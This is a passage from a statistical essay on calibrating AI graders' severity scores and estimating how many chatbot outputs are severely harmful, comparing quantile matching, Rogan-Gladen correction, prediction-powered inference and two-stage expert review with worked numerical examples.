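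The bell-curve formulas predict a larger error for matching than for regression, as in the essay study, but here matching had a slightly smaller error. Both results can be right because the formulas are for squared errors and continuous scores, while this study used absolute errors and whole-number scores. The comparison may also have favoured quantile matching. The paper's charts use each method's best result on the held-out data at any stage, and quantile matching updates with every new label, while isotonic calibration had only one stage. However, the researchers report that quantile matching still did better after both methods had used all the labels.

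The study pools all five score levels and gives no separate results for the ends of the scale. Errors there would barely change its distance measure. If the method misplaced one output in 1,000 by the full four points, the distance would rise by only 0.004.

For a grader score S, the formula finds the share of outputs that the grader scored S or lower, then returns the human score at the same percentile. This can go wrong for the highest scores, because the grader's highest score is always at the 100th percentile and therefore becomes the highest human score in the calibration sample.

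Suppose a score of 5 means severe harm, and that out of 100,000 outputs, experts would score 100 as 5 and the grader scores 2,000 as 5. If the calibration sample contains even one output that experts scored as 5, matching leaves all 2,000 outputs at 5, which is 20 times too many. If it contains none, as most random samples of 200 would, no output can get a 5.

Yet by the study's overall measures, stopping after 200 labels usually left the results only 5% to 6% worse than the best ones in the same run. A calibration sample that is large enough for ordinary scores can still be almost useless for rare ones.

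More detailed scores would help with outputs that share the top mark. One version of quantile matching uses the probability the grader assigns to each of the five scores, and reduced the distance from 0.26 to 0.24. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, trained regression models on the grader's written reasons as well as its score. They report consistent improvements over the original graders on the measures they optimised. The written reasons might help to distinguish a real threat from a quoted one when both have the same score, but a gain in average accuracy wouldn't show whether they do.

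The Upwork researchers also found that calibration reduced the difference in error between a small grader, GPT-OSS-20B, and a large one, GPT-5, from about 0.14 points to 0.02. But replacing both graders' scores with the same constant would have reduced the difference to zero. The researchers didn't compare their results with a constant, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement reflects useful grading.

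### The missing test of inversion

None of these studies compared inverted calibration with direct regression on AI graders' severity scores. Fiedler tested inversion on yes-or-no verdicts, where the scale has no severe end, and Pettersson and colleagues tested it on wealth maps. For severity scores, arguments for or against inversion still rely on algebra, simulations and data from other fields.

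Lyu and Thompson completed the first half of inverted calibration. For eight graders, they fitted curves that predict the grader's score from the worker's rating, but they used the curves only to describe the graders and did not solve them for the rating. The Dawid-Skene method in *Quantiles, Not Points* also starts by estimating how the grader scores outputs at each true level. It then uses Bayes' rule to account for how common each level is, which makes the result a direct estimate. As expected for such an estimate, it cut the average error by 30% but hardly improved the distribution.

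The clock drawings from the study by Zhang and colleagues could supply a direct test at little cost. Human raters have already scored 63,351 of them, and less than 1% got a 0, the worst score. A researcher could have an AI grader score 20,000 random drawings, of which about 150 would be human 0s, and then repeat these steps 1,000 times:

1. Choose a random calibration sample of 400 drawings and an enriched sample of 400 with equal numbers at each human score.
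2. On each sample, fit a constant, direct regression, isotonic calibration, distribution matching and inverted calibration. Also estimate the probability of a human 0 at each grader score.
3. Apply every method to the remaining drawings.
4. Record the errors in the average and in the number of 0s. Record the typical error separately for drawings with a human score of 0 and for drawings that the method itself rates worst.

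Algebraically, inverted calibration should be more accurate on drawings that humans scored 0, and direct regression on drawings with the lowest estimated scores. If the correlation were 0.7 and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, direct regression would count about 5 zeros and inverted calibration about 900, compared with the true 150. Whole-number scores from 0 to 5 don't follow a bell curve, so the experiment would show how inaccurate the formulas are in practice.

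The enriched sample would test the main argument for inversion, which is that selecting drawings by their human scores distorts the direct line but not the inverted one. A second human score for the 150 zeros and a random set of other drawings would distinguish shrinkage from errors by the first rater.

Clock drawings are very different from harmful chatbot outputs, so someone would have to repeat the test on harm scores. The cheapest part would be comparing two chatbots that differ a lot in severity. If their true average severities are 0.5 standard deviations apart and the correlation is 0.7, direct regression with one line for both chatbots should show about half the gap, and inverted calibration should show all of it. About 250 expert labels per chatbot would measure the true gap precisely enough to tell which estimate is closer. A true gap of 0.2 standard deviations would require about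 1,600 labels per chatbot.

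## Counting rare severe cases

A developer who only wants to know how many outputs are severe can turn the grader's score into a yes-or-no verdict, counting 7 or above as severe, and ask experts for a yes or no too. Inverted calibration and direct regression both have simple counterparts for yes-or-no verdicts. Researchers have compared these counterparts on AI graders, but the same comparison is missing for severity scores.

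The grader's sensitivity is the share of severe outputs that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unflagged, where "harmless" means anything below the cutoff. The false-positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. The developer wants to know the prevalence, which is the share above threshold.

Suppose 100 of the developer's 100,000 outputs are severe, a prevalence of 0.1%. The grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%.

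| | Severe | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.079% of the outputs, nearly 11 times the true prevalence. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why false positives matter much more than missed cases when a category is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false alarms. The paper adds that false alarms in its field usually come close to breaking the policy. So although the flagged share is useless as a count, a rise in it can still be a sign that content is getting worse.

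### Two ways to correct the flagged share

The flagged outputs are a mixture of severe and harmless ones:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

flagged share = false-positive rate + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence

The developer can then solve for the prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

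In the example, this is (1.079% − 1%) ÷ 0.79 = 0.1%, the correct rate. Rogan and Gladen proposed the correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The correction is inverted calibration for a scale with only two severities. It divides by 0.79, the slope of the line that predicts the flag from the expert's verdict.

The counterpart of direct regression uses predictive values, which are the shares of flagged and unflagged outputs that turn out to be severe. Here they are 80 ÷ 1,079, or 7.4%, and 20 ÷ 98,921, or 0.02%. Multiplying each by the share of outputs it applies to gives

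prevalence = 1.079% × 7.4% + 98.921% × 0.02% = 0.1%

The two methods agree as long as the prevalence stays the same. If it doubles to 0.2% and the grader's error rates don't change, the flagged share rises to 1.158%. Rogan-Gladen then gives 0.2%, but the old predictive values give only 0.106%.

This is shrinkage again, and it is severe because the correlation between the grader's flags and the experts' verdicts is only 0.24. The correlation is this low despite 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity because harmless outputs are so common that most flags are wrong. Direct estimates capture a fraction r² of a change in prevalence, which is about 6% here. *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms* (2021), which compares the same two corrections, also finds that a change in prevalence biases the predictive-value method more when one category is much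 rarer than the other.

Rogan-Gladen therefore works with enriched samples, as inverted calibration does, but the developer has to estimate the grader's error rates very precisely.

### What 300 labels can establish

Suppose a developer estimates the grader's specificity from 300 outputs that experts have confirmed are harmless. On average the grader will flag three of them, but the number varies by chance. The next table shows the resulting estimates if the developer knows that the sensitivity is exactly 80%.

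| False alarms among 300 | Chance of this result | Corrected prevalence | Severe outputs in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.35% | 1,349 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.94% | 936 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.52% | 520 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.10% | 100 |
| 4 or more | 35% | Below zero | None |

The standard error of the specificity is 0.57 percentage points. Dividing it by 0.79 gives a standard error of 0.73 points for the prevalence, about seven times the true prevalence. Experts would have to grade about 63,000 harmless outputs to reduce this error to half the true prevalence. Even if both error rates were known exactly, random variation in the number of false alarms among the 100,000 outputs would give the count of 100 a standard error of about 40.

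A mistake about the sensitivity distorts the estimate much less. If the developer assumed it was 60% instead of 80%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.13%.

A prevalence can't be negative, so software usually reports a negative estimate as zero. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to estimating how common a disease is, warns that this happens whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate. A developer who sees only the zero might take it as good news.

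An estimate based on predictive values is zero if the expert sample contains no severe cases, which happens 74% of the time with a random sample of 300. If the sample contains one severe case, the estimate is typically about 0.3%, three times the true rate.

With labels this scarce, the developer may do better to ignore the grader. Lee and colleagues, who recommend Rogan-Gladen, also work out when it is more precise than spending the same number of labels on a plain expert count. For a grader whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and a very large number of graded outputs, the condition is

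prevalence × (1 − prevalence) ≥ q × (1 − q) ÷ (2q − 1)²

At a prevalence of 0.1%, q has to be slightly above 99.9%. In the running example, estimating prevalence by counting the severe outputs among 300 random expert labels gives a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, which is a quarter of Rogan-Gladen's but still nearly twice the true prevalence.

Dividing the expert labels well between severe and harmless outputs helps somewhat. Lee and colleagues' rule for this suggests about 20 harmless outputs for each severe one here. But the rule assumes a nearly perfect grader and replaces the prevalence with the flagged share, which here is 11 times as large. Minimising their full variance formula gives about 250 harmless outputs for each severe one. An enriched sample with equal numbers of each would devote far too many labels to estimating the sensitivity.

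No choice of labels can make the correction work if the grader never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, the grader detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. According to the paper, if such a grader flags nothing, that puts no limit on the true rate, so only independent human labels can show how common the failures are.

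### Adjusted counts that fell to zero

*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on rare categories from a commercial database system. The system estimates how many of a company's records match a criterion written in plain language, such as customers who complained about a particular problem. A fast classifier scores up to 1,000 random records. The software converts each score into a probability that a slower language model would accept the record, averages the probabilities and multiplies by the number of records. The slower model's verdicts count as the truth, so the results don't show how well either model agrees with people.

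The researchers compared this method with two Rogan-Gladen-type corrections, one applied to flags and the other to average probabilities. They used 208 estimates for which the true count was above zero. The table gives the sum of the estimates divided by the sum of the true counts, so a ratio of 1 means the two totals match.

| True share of matching records | Averaged probabilities | Corrected flags | Corrected probabilities |
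|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | 1.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% to 5% | 1.58 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 5% to 20% | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Above 20% | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

The corrections worked well for common criteria, and came within 8% of the true total when prevalence was above 5%. When prevalence was below 1%, every corrected estimate was zero.

The researchers fitted one pair of error rates to many criteria, and the most likely explanation for this result is that rare criteria had a lower false-positive rate than the pooled one. If few records match a criterion, few may come close to matching it. Subtracting false positives at the pooled rate would then remove more flags than the criterion had. Random error alone would not explain the result, because it should have left some of the estimates above zero.

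Averaging probabilities was also inaccurate for rare criteria. Like direct regression, it pulls each estimate toward the average rate in the data used for fitting. In a larger study of 2,119 estimates, the probabilities summed to 1.01 times the true number of matches across all records, but for criteria that fewer than 1% of records matched, the estimates summed to 2.26 times the true total.

Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues also tried estimating each criterion's base rate from the unlabelled scores and then applying Bayes' rule. This brought the overall total to 0.96 times the truth but raised the median error from 29% to 67%. Among the criteria with the lowest estimated rates, the total fell from 1.09 times the truth to 0.05 times. A developer who checked only the overall total would therefore have chosen the worse method.

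### Error rates borrowed from another model

The pooled rates in SignalCount have the same weakness as the shared calibration that Fiedler tested on exam answers, and Fiedler also derived a formula for the error. Suppose an evaluator measures an AI judge's error rates on one model's answers and uses them to correct the verdicts on another model's. The error in the corrected share is then

[share × difference in sensitivity − (1 − share) × difference in specificity] ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

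where the share is the true one for the second model, the differences are the second model's rates minus the first's, and the divisor uses the first model's rates. As the judge gets closer to guessing, the divisor approaches zero and the same mismatch causes a larger error.

When Mistral Large graded mathematics answers, the corrected estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy was 7.3 percentage points too low, and the formula accounts for 5.4 of those points. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the divisor was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, and applying the same correction to both made the comparison more biased than using the raw verdicts.

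In Fiedler's data most answers were correct, so a difference in sensitivity usually mattered more than an equal difference in specificity. For rare severe outputs, a difference in specificity matters far more. Suppose a second chatbot has the same prevalence of 0.1%, but the grader wrongly flags 1.1% of its harmless outputs instead of 1%. Correcting with the first chatbot's rates gives the second an estimated prevalence of 0.23%, more than twice the true value, because of a difference too small to detect with a few hundred labels.

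### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses a sample of expert labels to correct for bias in the grader's average score. Suppose the grader gives 100,000 outputs an average severity of 3.1. In a random sample of 400 of them, the grader's average is 3.0 and the experts' is 2.4, so the grader scores 0.6 points too high on average. Subtracting 0.6 from 3.1 gives an estimate of 2.5.

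The method can also be written as an adjustment to the experts' average:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (grader's average over all outputs − grader's average in the sample)

The term in brackets shows whether the sample happened to contain milder or more severe outputs than usual, as judged by the grader. Basic prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1. A tuned version, PPI++, chooses the λ that minimises the random error. When the grader has scored far more outputs than the experts have, this λ is the slope of direct regression.

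With a tuned λ and plenty of grader scores, n expert labels estimate average severity as precisely as n ÷ (1 − r²) labels would without the grader, where r is the correlation between grader scores and expert labels. At a correlation of 0.7, the developer's 400 labels are therefore equivalent to 784. The gain is small for a weak grader. The best grader in O\*NET-BENCH explained 8.5% of the variance in workers' ratings, which would make 400 labels equivalent to about 437.

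The same formula applies to a prevalence, which is the average of verdicts coded as 1 for severe and 0 for harmless. Fiedler shows that if the expert labels come from a different model's outputs, only λ = 1 ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) removes the bias, which makes the estimate identical to Rogan-Gladen. In the example with 0.1% true prevalence, 300 random expert labels give the following typical errors.

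| λ | Method | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Expert labels only | 0.18 |
| 0.07 | Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.18 |
| 1 | Basic prediction-powered inference | 0.58 |
| 1.27 | Rogan-Gladen | 0.73 |

Tuned prediction-powered inference hardly improves on using the expert labels alone, because the grader's flags have a correlation of only 0.24 with the experts' verdicts. It makes the 300 expert labels as informative as about 319. Basic prediction-powered inference is three times less precise than ignoring the grader, because it adds the chance variation in false alarms to the estimate.

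*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this order holds generally for yes-or-no verdicts. If the expert labels are a large random sample of the outputs being counted, basic prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the grader is perfect, and the tuned version is at least as precise as the basic one. In large samples, the tuned version is equivalent to estimating the predictive values and averaging them, which is the counterpart of direct regression. Under these conditions, the counterpart of direct regression is therefore more precise than Rogan-Gladen, the counterpart of inversion.

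The researchers tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. Two AI judges predicted the votes for three pairs of models, and the researchers used a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair, as expert labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the tuned method and 76 to 96 points with Rogan-Gladen, which at the upper end covers almost every possible win rate.

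These win rates were all close to 50%, and the lowest prevalence Chen and colleagues simulated was 10%. They also left for future work changes in prevalence between the expert sample and the test outputs, which is where Rogan-Gladen has its advantage.

Fiedler's results support the tuned method when the evaluator has labels for each model. In law, Mistral Large marked 72% of Gemma 3's answers as correct, when the true figure was 33%. The tuned method estimated 37%, with a 95% interval from 29% to 45%. Rogan-Gladen with error rates taken from the other model estimated 35%, but its interval ran from 0% to 65%. The tuned method was less successful in biology, where it correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the lead at 14 or 15 points instead of 5.

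### When there are too few labels to tune

The best λ has to be estimated, and a small sample may give a poor estimate. Eyre and Madras (2024) studied this in *Regression for the Mean*, using more than 50,000 answers that people had marked as refusals or not, from several language models. They repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled answers, then estimated how often each model refused. Compared with using the labels alone, the tuned method reduced the error by about 30% for some models and increased it by as much as 20% for others.

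The problem arises because the formula for λ divides the covariance between labels and grader verdicts by the variance of the verdicts. If the grader nearly always gives the same verdict, that variance is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the covariance. Eyre and Madras compared a case where tuning worked with one where it failed. The best λ was similar in both, but the grader's verdicts varied twice as much where tuning worked.

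The proposed remedy is ridge regression, which adds a positive constant to the variance before dividing, moving λ closer to zero. In the case where tuning had failed, this brought the error about 10% below the error from using the labels alone. Fitting an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line worked about as well. The gains over using the labels alone were largest at around 20 labels, and with larger samples the ridge version was nearly identical to ordinary tuning.

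A grader that flags 1% of outputs has very little variance, so this problem is likely when counting rare cases, even with 300 labels. If the sample contains no severe outputs, the estimated λ and prevalence are both zero. If it contains one severe output among four flagged ones, the estimated λ is 0.25, more than three times the best value. Ridge regression can reduce the error from a bad λ, but it can't make up for severe cases missing from the sample.

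Borrowing labels from related evaluations doesn't solve the problem either. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use labels from other tasks to learn how to convert a grader's scores. They prove that in large samples a conversion that only shifts and rescales the scores can't improve on tuning, so any gain has to come from a curved conversion. A flag has only two values, so any conversion of it is a shift and a rescaling. A developer who hopes to benefit from other evaluations should therefore keep the full 0-to-10 scores.

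### Two-stage expert review

Developers can also use the grader only to decide what the experts read. In two-stage review, the grader divides the outputs into flagged and unflagged groups, and experts grade a random sample from each. The developer multiplies the severe share in each sample by the size of its group and adds the results to estimate the number of severe cases. This is the predictive-value method with the expert labels allocated where they are most useful, and it requires no assumption about the grader's accuracy.

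Suppose experts read 300 of the 1,079 flagged outputs and 300 of the 98,921 unflagged ones. They should find about 22 severe outputs among the flagged 300, which gives an estimate of about 80 in the whole flagged group, with a 95% interval from roughly 50 to 110. This estimate is useful, and the developer also gets about 22 real examples to study.

The unflagged group contains 20 severe outputs, and there is a 94% chance that the experts find none of them. How many could there be if the sample contains none? If a share p of the unflagged outputs were severe, a random 300 would contain none with probability

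(1 − p)^300

At p = 1% this is 5%, so the data can't rule out rates up to about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the 95% limit is about 3 divided by the sample size. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues use a 90% version when a sample contains no matching record. One percent of the unflagged outputs is about 980. The developer can therefore say only that the 100,000 outputs contain between about 50 and 1,100 severe ones, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from cases the grader may have missed.

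Reading more unflagged outputs lowers the limit slowly.

| Unflagged outputs read | Chance of finding none of the 20 | Upper limit on missed cases if none found |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 94% | 980 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 290 |
| 3,000 | 54% | 97 |
| 10,000 | 12% | 28 |

In the 6% of reviews where the experts find a severe output among the 300 unflagged ones, the estimate rises by about 330. The method is right on average only because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates.

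If the developer cared only about the upper limit, a plain random sample would be better. Finding no severe case in 600 random outputs would put the limit at about 500 for all 100,000, half as high as with two-stage review. But the developer would then have no evidence that any outputs were severe. A compromise is to read 100 flagged outputs and 500 unflagged ones, which lowers the limit on missed cases to about 590 but nearly doubles the random error in the flagged count, from 14 to 27.

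A developer can also use the grader's scores to choose which unflagged outputs experts read. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues describe ABae, a database method that groups records by score and has an expensive model label a sample from each group. A developer could do the same with experts, having them read more outputs that scored 5 or 6 than outputs that scored 0. The experts are then more likely to find missed cases if most of those scored just below the cutoff. This doesn't help with severe outputs that the grader scored as completely harmless, and the developer still needs a big sample from the large lowest-scoring group to rule out that it contains many severe cases.

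Even a low rate of severe outputs in that group can add up to many missed cases. In the larger SignalCount study, the slower model gave a positive verdict on 0.42% of the records that the classifier scored below its cutoff. If the same share of the developer's unflagged outputs were severe, that group would contain more than 400 severe outputs.

Comparing two chatbots is easier than counting either one's severe outputs. Suppose the first chatbot has 100 severe outputs in 100,000, the second has 200, and the grader catches 80% of each chatbot's severe outputs. If experts read 300 flagged outputs from each, the estimated numbers of severe outputs among those flagged will be about 80 and 160, and the difference of 80 will have a standard error of about 24. The developer can be fairly confident that the second chatbot is worse, without knowing the false-positive rates. The Rogan-Gladen estimate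 of the difference would be 100, with a standard error of 57 even if the error rates were known perfectly.

The comparison requires the grader to catch the same share of severe outputs from both chatbots. If it caught 80% of the first chatbot's 100 severe outputs and only 40% of the second's 200, both flagged groups would contain 80 severe outputs and the chatbots would look equally safe. Reading the flagged outputs wouldn't reveal the difference, and reading 300 unflagged outputs from each chatbot probably wouldn't either.
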